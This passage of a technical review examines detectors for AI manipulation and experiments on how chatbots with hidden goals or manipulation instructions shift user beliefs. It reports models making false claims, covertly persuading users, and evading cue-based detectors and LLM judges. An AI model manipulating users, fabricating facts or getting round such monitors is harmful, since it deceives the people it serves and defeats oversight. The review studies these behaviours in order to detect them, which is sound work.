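| Companion-app study | The app's own instructions | Researchers | Single replies | Not labelled |
| Claude.ai study | Ordinary requests | Real users | Conversations | Not labelled |

Zaman and colleagues come closest in principle, because they define rational persuasion as an appeal to verifiable evidence and distinguish it from manipulation. But an accurate answer in their sales environment isn't necessarily persuasive. For example, a seller who truthfully answers a question about a battery's capacity may not have offered any reason to buy.

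As of December 2026, no published dataset appears to label both rational persuasion and manipulation in model-written text. Like unmarked news text, conversations without a manipulation label can't be used as examples of rational persuasion, because many of them, such as the summary of Italy's nuclear referendum, contain hardly any persuasion.

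## Building a detector and calculating its error rates

No dataset labels both kinds of influence in model-written text, so researchers have tested detectors on partial substitutes: the chatbot conversations in ChatbotManip, the short human comments in SafePersuasion and the film dialogue in MentalManip. Their methods range from training a small model on labelled examples to prompting a large model to analyse each speaker before classifying the text.

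### Training a small model

An encoder is a language model that turns text into lists of numbers representing its meaning, which another program can classify. BERT, the best-known encoder, dates from 2018 and can't process a long conversation at once. The conversations in ChatbotManip average more than 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Contro and colleagues had BERT encode each sentence separately. They passed the results to a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards. The final layer gives eight scores between 0 and 1, one for each of the seven tactics and one for manipulation in general.

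The researchers split the conversations into five parts, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part. A developer copying this method should keep all conversations about the same scenario in one part. Otherwise, the detector may be tested on a scenario it was also trained on, such as one with an airport assistant.

The BERT detector's F1, averaged across the labels, was 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received only the conversations and the definitions, scored 0.62. Two other small models, Longformer and DeBERTa, had higher accuracy than the BERT detector (0.78, against 0.68) but lower F1 (0.52 and 0.48). Accuracy here counts each label separately, so it favours models that rarely flag the less common tactics.

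On manipulation in general, the BERT detector had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81. A program that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of about 0.80, because about two-thirds of the conversations count as manipulative, going by the annotators' judgements of each type of prompt. Gemini did better, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96. But in 100 conversations, 67 of them manipulative, it would correctly flag about 64 and wrongly flag about 10 of the 33 harmless ones.

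The trained detector was better than Gemini at finding gaslighting (F1 of 0.75 against 0.63), possibly because it could learn from the labels how broadly the annotators applied the definition of gaslighting. It missed about four in five cases of reciprocity pressure, in which the chatbot does a favour before making its request. Its main advantage is its small size, because it could run on a user's own device without sending private conversations to another company.

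### Prompting with definitions and examples

Kong and colleagues tested three general-purpose models on all 1,887 comments in SafePersuasion, using three prompts. The first contained only definitions and an instruction. The second added two randomly chosen examples of rational persuasion and two of manipulation. The third used the phrase "Let's think step by step" to ask for reasoning.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
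|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Definitions | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.795 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4.1 | With examples | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.722 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 0.723 | 0.599 | 0.841 | 0.699 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Definitions | 0.661 | 0.534 | 0.899 | 0.670 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | With examples | 0.730 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step by step | 0.674 | 0.547 | 0.874 | 0.673 |
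| Llama 3.2 3B | Definitions | 0.582 | 0.472 | 0.890 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With examples | 0.698 | 0.580 | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Step by step | 0.571 | 0.463 | 0.902 | 0.612 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.62, which is higher than Llama's score without examples.

Adding examples raised accuracy for all three models, but mainly by making them flag fewer comments. Precision went up and recall went down each time, much as if the developer had raised a threshold. For Claude, recall fell so far that F1 fell too. The trade-off may suit developers who want fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show that the examples taught the models to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart. In the tests by Contro and colleagues, including five labelled conversations in the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro's average F1 at 0.62.

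Step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1 and Llama and raised it by about one point for Claude. With it, GPT-4.1 caught more manipulation but also gave more false alarms.

Llama gave no usable answer for 16 to 35 comments, depending on the prompt, and Claude gave none for 3 to 8. Kong and colleagues left these out of the scores, and they are too few to matter much here. But an operator would have to decide whether to count an unanswered case as a flag, since some of the comments were harmless arguments about sensitive subjects.

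The models were worse at naming techniques. Kong and colleagues tested this separately on the rational and the manipulative comments, so the models only had to choose among techniques of the correct type. Claude, when given examples, had the best result, naming the right manipulative technique 66.6% of the time. But 418 of the 632 comments in this test were negative emotional appeals, so a model that always gave that answer would have been right 66.1% of the time. These models aren't yet accurate enough for a developer to rely on them to tell users which technique a chatbot is using.

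### Analysing the speakers first

*Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to reduce the number of manipulative conversations that GPT-4 misses in MentalManip. The model first summarises each speaker's aims separately, using the whole conversation each time. It then receives the conversation again with both summaries and decides whether the conversation contains manipulation.

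They tested it on a sample of MentalManip conversations on which all the annotators had agreed. The error counts imply that about 605 were manipulative and 270 were not.

| Prompt | Manipulative conversations missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 187 | 96 | 0.677 |
| Three examples | 180 | 94 | 0.687 |
| Step by step | 159 | 101 | 0.703 |
| Summaries of intent | 130 | 110 | 0.726 |

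With the summaries, GPT-4 caught 57 more manipulative conversations but wrongly flagged 14 more harmless ones. Ma and colleagues consider this worthwhile because they want to catch psychological abuse early. It would be less attractive to a chatbot operator, since the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged rose from about 36% to 41%. Flagging every conversation would have been right 69% of the time, because most of the sample was manipulative.

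To check the summaries, two annotators identified the manipulator in 50 manipulative conversations, and the summaries identified the same person in 82% of them. The check did not include harmless conversations, where a summary might wrongly describe someone's motive as selfish. This matters for chatbots that sell things, because even an accurate summary could mislead a detector. A summary of the honest reply about the backup drive could correctly state that the chatbot wants the user to buy one, and a detector might treat that aim as evidence of manipulation.

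*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) has the model look at behaviour before motives. In the first stage, the model lists what each person says and does, including non-verbal cues such as a sigh, and notes where words and actions conflict. In the second, it uses the list to infer each person's attitudes, decide whether anyone is manipulating someone else, and name the technique. The idea comes from self-perception theory in psychology, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour.

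With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on MultiManip, the small reality-show dataset, to 0.42, compared with 0.27 for a plain prompt and 0.34 for step-by-step reasoning. On MentalManip, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.45. These figures can't be compared with those for intent summaries, because naming the techniques is much harder than answering yes or no.

The F1 scores in the SELF-PERCEPT study are unreliable. On MultiManip, the method has a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.37. But F1 can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over techniques in the same way, so it should be at most 0.26. Either the three figures come from different calculations or at least one is wrong.

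A developer could adapt the first stage to chatbot text, which contains no sighs, by comparing what the chatbot claims with what it does. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that the decision is entirely theirs and then bring up the premium plan for the fourth time.

### How much newer models might help

The large models in these tests are now old. Ma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, GPT-4o is from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025. Their scores are a poor guide to how well a model released in late 2026 would do with the same prompts, so a developer should rerun the tests before choosing a method. The elaborate prompts may also help less with newer models that reason before they answer.

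In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether chatbot replies broke rules against undesirable behaviour. It agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). This shows that a recent model can apply some written rules to chatbot replies almost as consistently as people do, although the task was not to separate manipulation from rational persuasion.

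Better models will not make the labels more reliable. A detector that matched SafePersuasion's labels much more often than the two annotators agreed with each other might just have learned the annotators' labeling habits.

### From test scores to false alarms

Kong and colleagues report precision and recall, but an operator also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a detector wrongly flags. We can calculate it from the published figures. Given only definitions, GPT-4.1 caught 79.5% of the 722 manipulative comments, or about 574. These were 61.5% of all the comments it flagged, so it flagged about 933, including about 359 rational ones. There were 1,165 rational comments in total, so the false-positive rate was 359/1,165, or about 0.31.

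If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 replies at four base rates. The 38% is SafePersuasion's own rate. The 8.8% is the share of replies with manipulative cues when Google DeepMind researchers gave a model a covert goal but didn't tell it to manipulate. The 1.9% comes from simulated conversations in which the model only had to help, and the 1% is hypothetical.

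| Manipulative replies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 304 | 78 | 190 | 62% |
| 8.8% | 70 | 18 | 281 | 20% |
| 1.9% | 15 | 4 | 302 | 5% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 305 | Under 3% |

If 8.8% of replies are manipulative, the detector would flag 351 of every 1,000 replies, and 70 of those would be manipulative. At one minute each, someone would need almost six hours to read the flagged replies. Adding examples to the prompt would reduce the false-positive rate to about 23%, but precision would rise only from 20% to 23%.

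All this assumes that the error rates carry over to new text, which they may not. SafePersuasion's harmless comments are all arguments, whereas ordinary chatbot traffic also contains recipes, translations and computer code, which should be easy to recognise as harmless. Suppose that 1% of replies are manipulative, that only a fifth of the harmless replies argue for anything, and that the detector never flags the rest. It would then raise about 61 false alarms per 1,000 replies instead of 305, and its precision would be about 12%, so seven out of eight flags would still be wrong.

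At a base rate of 1%, a detector with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.8% for half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 8.8%, it would need a false-positive rate of 7.7%. A developer can use these figures as targets, and should measure the false-positive rate on replies from the chatbot that the detector will monitor.

A detector this inaccurate shouldn't block replies automatically, but it could help compare two versions of a chatbot. If an update raised the share of manipulative replies from 1% to 5%, the detector would flag 33.3% of replies instead of 31.3%. With about 4,500 replies from each version, that difference would be roughly twice its standard error. The comparison works only if the update doesn't change the false-positive rate, but an update that made the chatbot give more honest warnings might change it.

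### Detecting persuasion written by models

Changes in writing style can alter a detector's error rates considerably. The drop that Modzelewski and colleagues found for subtle rewriting was an average, and it varied widely between detectors. The table shows F1 for two of the four detectors on English news passages. The detectors received no examples. Each figure for model-written text is averaged over text from four models.

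| Text | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten to be more persuasive | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Written freely from a summary | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten to be subtler | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Paraphrasing made little difference, so machine authorship alone doesn't seem to make persuasion harder to detect. The models probably overdid the persuasion when told to be persuasive, which would explain the high scores for free writing. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. A developer who tests a detector only on text from a model told to be persuasive could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will catch subtler persuasion.

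On the ChangeMyView passages, the detectors were hardly better than a program that flags every passage as persuasive. Half of the passages were persuasive, so such a program would have an F1 of 0.667. On the human originals, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.667 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.623. A general persuasion detector may therefore work poorly on forum arguments.

Modzelewski and colleagues also measured 196 features of the English texts. In the subtle rewrites, models used "might" more often than people did and relied more on plain statements. An honest adviser also writes this way when the evidence is uncertain, so neither feature is a sign of manipulation.

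### Checking an LLM judge

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared an LLM judge's verdicts with those of people. The judge used a prompt containing examples to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They tested it on 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations. Crowd workers made 5,401 annotations of whether particular cues were present, and experts and the researchers added more.

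The researchers tested clear and difficult cases separately. Two to five professors who study influence labelled the clear cases, which were obvious examples of each cue being present or absent. On these cases, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. The difficult set had up to 100 replies per cue, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. On this set, accuracy fell to 0.573 and precision to 0.699.

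Neither accuracy figure applies to ordinary replies, because one set contains only easy cases and the other leaves out the obviously harmless ones. The difficult set also can't show how many subtle cues the judge misses, since it contains only replies an earlier judge had flagged. To find that out, people would need to label a random sample of replies the judge passed.

The experts also labelled a few of the difficult replies. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15, and their agreement with the lay annotators was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of the cues than lay people's labels do. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample was small and an alpha of 0.15 is very low. It isn't clear that anyone's labels for these replies are good enough to show whether the judge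 is right.

Another way to test a judge is to measure its agreement with human labels on texts that weren't used to adjust its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 540 texts, then tested it on 108 others. Agreement for a DeepSeek judge fell from a weighted kappa of 0.555 to 0.350, while a Kimi judge stayed at 0.71. The drop showed that the DeepSeek judge's earlier agreement was partly a product of the adjustments.

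Comparing a judge's kappa with the kappa between people can also mislead. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. One label had four options for what became of the chatbot's original claim. On that label, the judge's kappa with a person (0.52) was almost as high as the kappa between two people (0.54), but when both people had chosen the same option, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. With just two options, keeping the claim or dropping it, this rose to 85.2%, so the judge could make that simple distinction but not the finer one.

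Testing a judge also requires known examples of every strategy it is supposed to detect. The judge used by Yue and colleagues found no cases of two of the 15 strategies it checked for, doubling down and denying facts, in 13,000 dialogues. The researchers suggest that safety training has taught models to avoid these strategies. That may be true, but a judge that couldn't recognise them would also find none. Testing the judge on a few dialogues written to contain them would help distinguish these explanations.

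False alarms can also add up when a judge checks for several cues. If it wrongly finds each of eight cues in 1% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, it will flag 7.7% of harmless replies for at least one cue. The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues seems to do better. It flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model just had to help, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 2%. The rate could be higher when a model argues for a policy, because such replies contain more warnings and criticism of opponents.

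A developer who knows the judge's recall and false-positive rate can correct the share of replies it flags. If $q$ is that share, the estimated base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The 8.8% used earlier is the share of replies that DeepMind's judge flagged, so it depends on the judge's error rates. If the judge's recall on those replies was 0.938, as it was on the clear cases, the true share would be 7.4% with a false-positive rate of 2%, or 4.3% with a rate of 5%. Recall is probably lower on subtle cues, which would raise both estimates.

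## Checking whether detected manipulation changes what people believe

A detector could match its annotators' labels perfectly and still flag replies that don't change what readers believe or do. To test for an effect, researchers have to let people talk to a chatbot, count the manipulative cues in its replies, and measure what those people believe and do afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 participants. They measured how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) separately from how often people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it (efficacy).

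### Two sets of instructions and a stack of flip cards

The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). About a third of the participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to it when it had the covert goal but was instead told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group had no chatbot and read short arguments on flip cards. The cards were one-sided too, so all three groups received biased information.

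An LLM judge checked the chatbot's replies for eight cues. Five also appear in other schemes: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. A sixth, doubt in the user's perception, includes gaslighting. The other two are false promises, which offer a reward that will almost certainly never arrive, and doubt in the environment, which makes users distrust the people around them or institutions such as the news media.

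The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that kind of text. They measured beliefs and actions in all three domains.

| Domain | Belief, from 0 to 100 | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a proposal, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus to a campaign group |
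| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Asking to speak to a financial adviser | Investing a bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

A belief counted as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint. It counted as strengthened if the participant started on the same side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they made choices about money they thought they could keep.

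### Many more cues, slightly more effect

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the policy replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal, but the effects on people differed much less between the two conditions.

The study reports effects as odds ratios. In finance, 316 participants strengthened their belief after talking to the model instructed to manipulate and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. With the flip cards, the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot worked no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a covert goal.

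| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Action without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The two chatbot conditions differed significantly in only three of the twelve comparisons: strengthened belief in finance and both belief measures in health. None of the four policy comparisons was significant, although policy is the only domain where the researchers know the number of cues differed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make a model more successful.

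The instructions to manipulate may have had a small effect. The odds ratio was higher with them than with the goal alone in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and tied in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same people appear in several of them, but the pattern is hard to explain if the instructions had no effect. In the policy domain, about 49% of the participants who started out opposed changed sides when the model had instructions to manipulate, against 46% when it had only the goal. The margin of error on that gap is about plus or minus six points, so the instructions might have added nothing or as much as nine points.

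The model with only a covert goal used no detected cue in 91% of its policy replies, yet it flipped more people than the cards did (46% against 31%). Most of its advantage probably came from ordinary argument or from the back-and-forth of a conversation. The efficacy measure can't separate these from manipulation, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". A third chatbot that argued openly and honestly for the same goal would have been a more informative control than the cards.

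Health was the exception. Participants who talked to a model given only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than those who read the cards. They also rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the chatbots in the other domains. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, participants there were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Developers could therefore reach different conclusions about a detector depending on whether they test its flags against beliefs or actions.

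### Why the correlations don't show what works

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue had different outcomes from those without it. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show less change in beliefs and actions, while those with othering or attempts to induce doubt in the environment tended to show more belief change.

The model chose when to use each cue and may have used fear when a user was already resisting, much as persuaders in the charity dialogues seem to have done with guilt. This means fear appeals don't necessarily put people off. Suppose fear has no effect. A model talks to 100 stubborn users, of whom 20% will change their minds whatever it says, and 100 receptive users, of whom 60% will. It uses fear on 60 of the stubborn users and 20 of the receptive ones.

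| | Users | Changed their minds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with fear | 80 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 30% |
| Conversations without fear | 120 | 8 + 48 = 56 | 47% |

Fear appears to cut the model's success by 17 points, although it did nothing.

The positive correlations could be misleading too. The model might use othering more often when it argues about certain policies, and people might be easier to persuade on those policies for other reasons. The researchers tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some significant results may be due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. To show that a cue changes beliefs, an experimenter would have to add it at random to some replies and leave it out of otherwise identical ones.

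### Persuasion by facts, including false ones

Other experiments have randomly assigned persuasion strategies, but not single cues. The largest are the three reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Across the three, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

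The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested models that were each instructed to use one of eight approaches, and found that providing facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches from psychology did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

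Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the chatbot made about 22 claims in a conversation of a few minutes, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

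The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuade. A Llama model told to fabricate information became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

In their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. To test whether the number of claims mattered, the researchers limited the AI to the writing speed and message length of a human debater. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than elite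 debaters who had received coaching. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of making fewer claims from other effects of shorter, slower messages.

The same project measured real donations. After talking to an AI that gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves, participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

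These results show a serious gap in detectors that look for techniques. A chatbot can persuade people with a long, calm list of claims, a third of them false, without using any of the eight cues. The closest cue, false promises, covers only claims about a reward, so it misses plain misstatements about the world. Such a detector might well classify the battery message, which cites an invented trial, as rational persuasion, as SafePersuasion's scheme does.

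A developer therefore needs a separate step that extracts factual claims and checks them. The preprint suggests that this is practical, because when a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a step would catch the claim about the battery trial, but not the fee missing from the fund message.

### Predicting belief change from a transcript

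Shen and colleagues tested whether manipulation detectors predict belief change. They took prompts from earlier projects, including MentalManip, PersuSafety and a study of courtroom manipulation, and had GPT-4o apply them to all 1,035 PUPPET conversations. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with how much each participant's belief rating had changed.

The correlation with the size of the shift was −0.02 for the MentalManip prompt, 0.04 for the courtroom prompt, and −0.02 for PersuSafety's check for unethical strategies, all indistinguishable from zero. Only a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness correlated significantly with the shift, and that correlation was weak (0.14).

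This test puts the detectors at a slight disadvantage. Shen and colleagues measured the size of each belief shift regardless of direction, so a participant who moved away from a pushy chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved toward it. GPT-4o also wrote the conversations it was judging, and it may be poor at noticing its own tactics. Still, these results don't justify treating a manipulation flag as a sign that the user's beliefs changed.

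The researchers then asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the participant's starting belief. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

The models' predictions had large errors, although the correlations look encouraging. Participants' ratings moved up or down by just under 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would give the same average error. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was off by 14.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 70B was off by 16.6, slightly worse than predicting no change. Some of the correlation may also come from participants' starting beliefs rather than the conversation, since someone who begins at 95 can rise by only five points. These four models are old, and newer ones might do better.

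### A hidden goal may be enough

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a better control than flip cards. Its 233 participants discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The control group talked to a neutral chatbot that tried to help them. A second group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, and a third to one that also had a set of established psychological tactics.

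The study measured whether participants rated the option the chatbot was secretly promoting above the best option. For financial decisions, the odds of this were 5.24 times as high with the hidden goal alone as with the neutral chatbot, and 7.96 times as high when the chatbot also had the tactics. For emotional decisions, the corresponding odds ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. If 20% of people preferred the promoted option after talking to the neutral chatbot, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to 57%.

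The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics added anything overall. The groups averaged fewer than 80 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the decisions were hypothetical. But the result fits the DeepMind finding that a model with a covert goal can be almost as effective as one told to manipulate, even when few cues are detected in its output. A developer looking for manipulation might learn more from the operator's instructions to the chatbot than from the chatbot's choice of words.

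In both studies, the chatbot spent the whole conversation on the topic it was meant to change people's views about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

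Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point toward the chatbot's position, too small a change to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a tiny effect that just reached statistical significance. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among the people who encountered these arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. People in the covert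 group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

This is reassuring about one quiet change to a chatbot's instructions on one political issue. It is much weaker evidence about a companion app designed to keep a lonely user online, because there the topic comes up every time the user tries to leave.

The covert replies would also be hard for a technique-based detector to catch. It is reasonable to say that basic income might help people who lose their jobs to automation, and a detector given only one such reply would have no grounds to flag it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and look for a change in how political its answers are.

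### Whether the label is still worth having

Manipulation labels could be useful even if they don't predict how far people's beliefs move, because belief change is arguably a poor test of a manipulation detector. In the experiments with expert persuaders, an AI arguing with facts moved people by about 14 points. A detector whose scores closely followed belief change would therefore give high scores to factual persuasion, as a general persuasion detector does. A more useful test would be whether people reverse the belief changes caused by flagged replies once they learn what the chatbot left out or made up.

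Another good reason to keep the label is process harm, which is the harm of being manipulated, whether or not it works. A chatbot that tells a bereaved user that their family will blame them has treated the user badly, even if the user ignores it. But this reason holds only where the label is right, and the experts and the judge barely agreed on the difficult replies in the DeepMind study. Process harm alone is therefore a strong reason to act on blatant threats and invented deadlines, but a weak reason to act on borderline appeals to fear, where blocking a reply might suppress an honest warning.

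Regulators need more than a count of manipulative cues, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also depends on outcomes. A low count doesn't rule out a violation either, since people in the finance experiments moved their money in response to a chatbot that hadn't been instructed to manipulate them. Training a model to reduce the count could produce one that avoids appeals to guilt and fear but still persuades people with false statistics.

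Google uses both kinds of measurement. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that the company has added an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google bases its tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the methods from the DeepMind study.

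The level is defined by what a model could do to people, so efficacy is more directly relevant to it than the number of cues. But the experiments measured efficacy with petitions to invented organisations and bonuses of a few dollars. King acknowledges that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says that Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

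## Specifying the test set that is still missing

Developers can't use the datasets published so far to measure how well a detector separates rational persuasion from manipulation in a chatbot's replies. The table compares the main datasets.

| Dataset | Who wrote the text | What the labels record | Own label for rational persuasion | Single text or conversation | Languages | Truth checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
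| Winning Arguments | Forum users | Whether the poster's view changed | No | Both | English | No |
| Persuasion for Good | Pairs of strangers | Strategies, donations | No | Conversation | English | No |
| SemEval-2020 propaganda data | Journalists | Propaganda techniques | No | Single articles | English | No |
| Anthropic's persuasion data | People and Claude models | Agreement before and after reading | No | Single arguments | English | No |
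| MentalManip | Screenwriters | Manipulation, technique, vulnerability | No | Conversation | English | No |
| MultiManip | Reality-show participants | Manipulation, technique | No | Conversation | English | No |
| SafePersuasion | Forum users | Rational or manipulative, technique | Yes | Single comments | English | No |
| ChatbotManip | Three language models | Manipulation, seven tactics | No | Conversation | English | No |
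| CogManip | Thirteen language models | Fifteen strategies | No | Conversation | Chinese, English | No, though a judge scored fabrication |
| PUPPET | GPT-4o and real users | Belief change | No | Conversation | English | No |
| IMPACTeen | A language model, with human edits | Influence, techniques, consequences | No | Both | Polish, translated into English | No |

Only SafePersuasion has a label for rational persuasion, but people wrote all its comments. No project in the table systematically checked claims against evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did, but didn't label manipulation.

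A test set that filled these gaps would contain:

- conversations in which several language models advise users
- matched replies that argue for the same choice, one by rational and one by manipulative means
- separate fields for technique, truth, omission and use of the user's weaknesses, along with an overall verdict that allows "both" and "neither"
- answers from at least five annotators per reply, from different countries, with every individual answer kept
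- a random sample of ordinary conversations, to estimate the base rate

A university group could build most of this, but the random sample requires a chatbot company willing to label its own traffic or give researchers access to it.

### Matched replies

Two texts are contrastive examples if they differ in one respect and that difference changes the correct label. A detector that flags all persuasion, or every mention of children, will get one of the two wrong. Some existing datasets contain pairs, but the texts in each pair differ in the wrong respect. Szczęsny and colleagues generated counterparts without any social influence for 40 of their texts, so these pairs test for influence but not for manipulation. Shen and colleagues paired harmful goals with prosocial ones, but a test of the means of persuasion has to keep the goal the same.

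The two replies about the backup drive recommend the same purchase, but they differ in more than manipulation. The manipulative one is shorter (38 words to 46), doesn't hedge as the rational one does, and is the only one that gives orders. A detector could tell them apart by these features without detecting the guilt or the false deadline. A better manipulative version would copy the rational reply and change one sentence to "A basic external drive costs about $60, but only until midnight." The tone would stay calm, but the deadline would be invented if the price isn't going to change.

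A developer can check for such giveaways by training a simple program on length, punctuation and hedging words alone. If the program picks out the manipulative reply in much more than half of the pairs, the pairs need rewriting. Matching can also go too far. Real manipulation is sometimes blunt, and a set in which every manipulative reply sounds reasonable would barely test how a detector handles threats. The random sample should supply some of the blunter cases.

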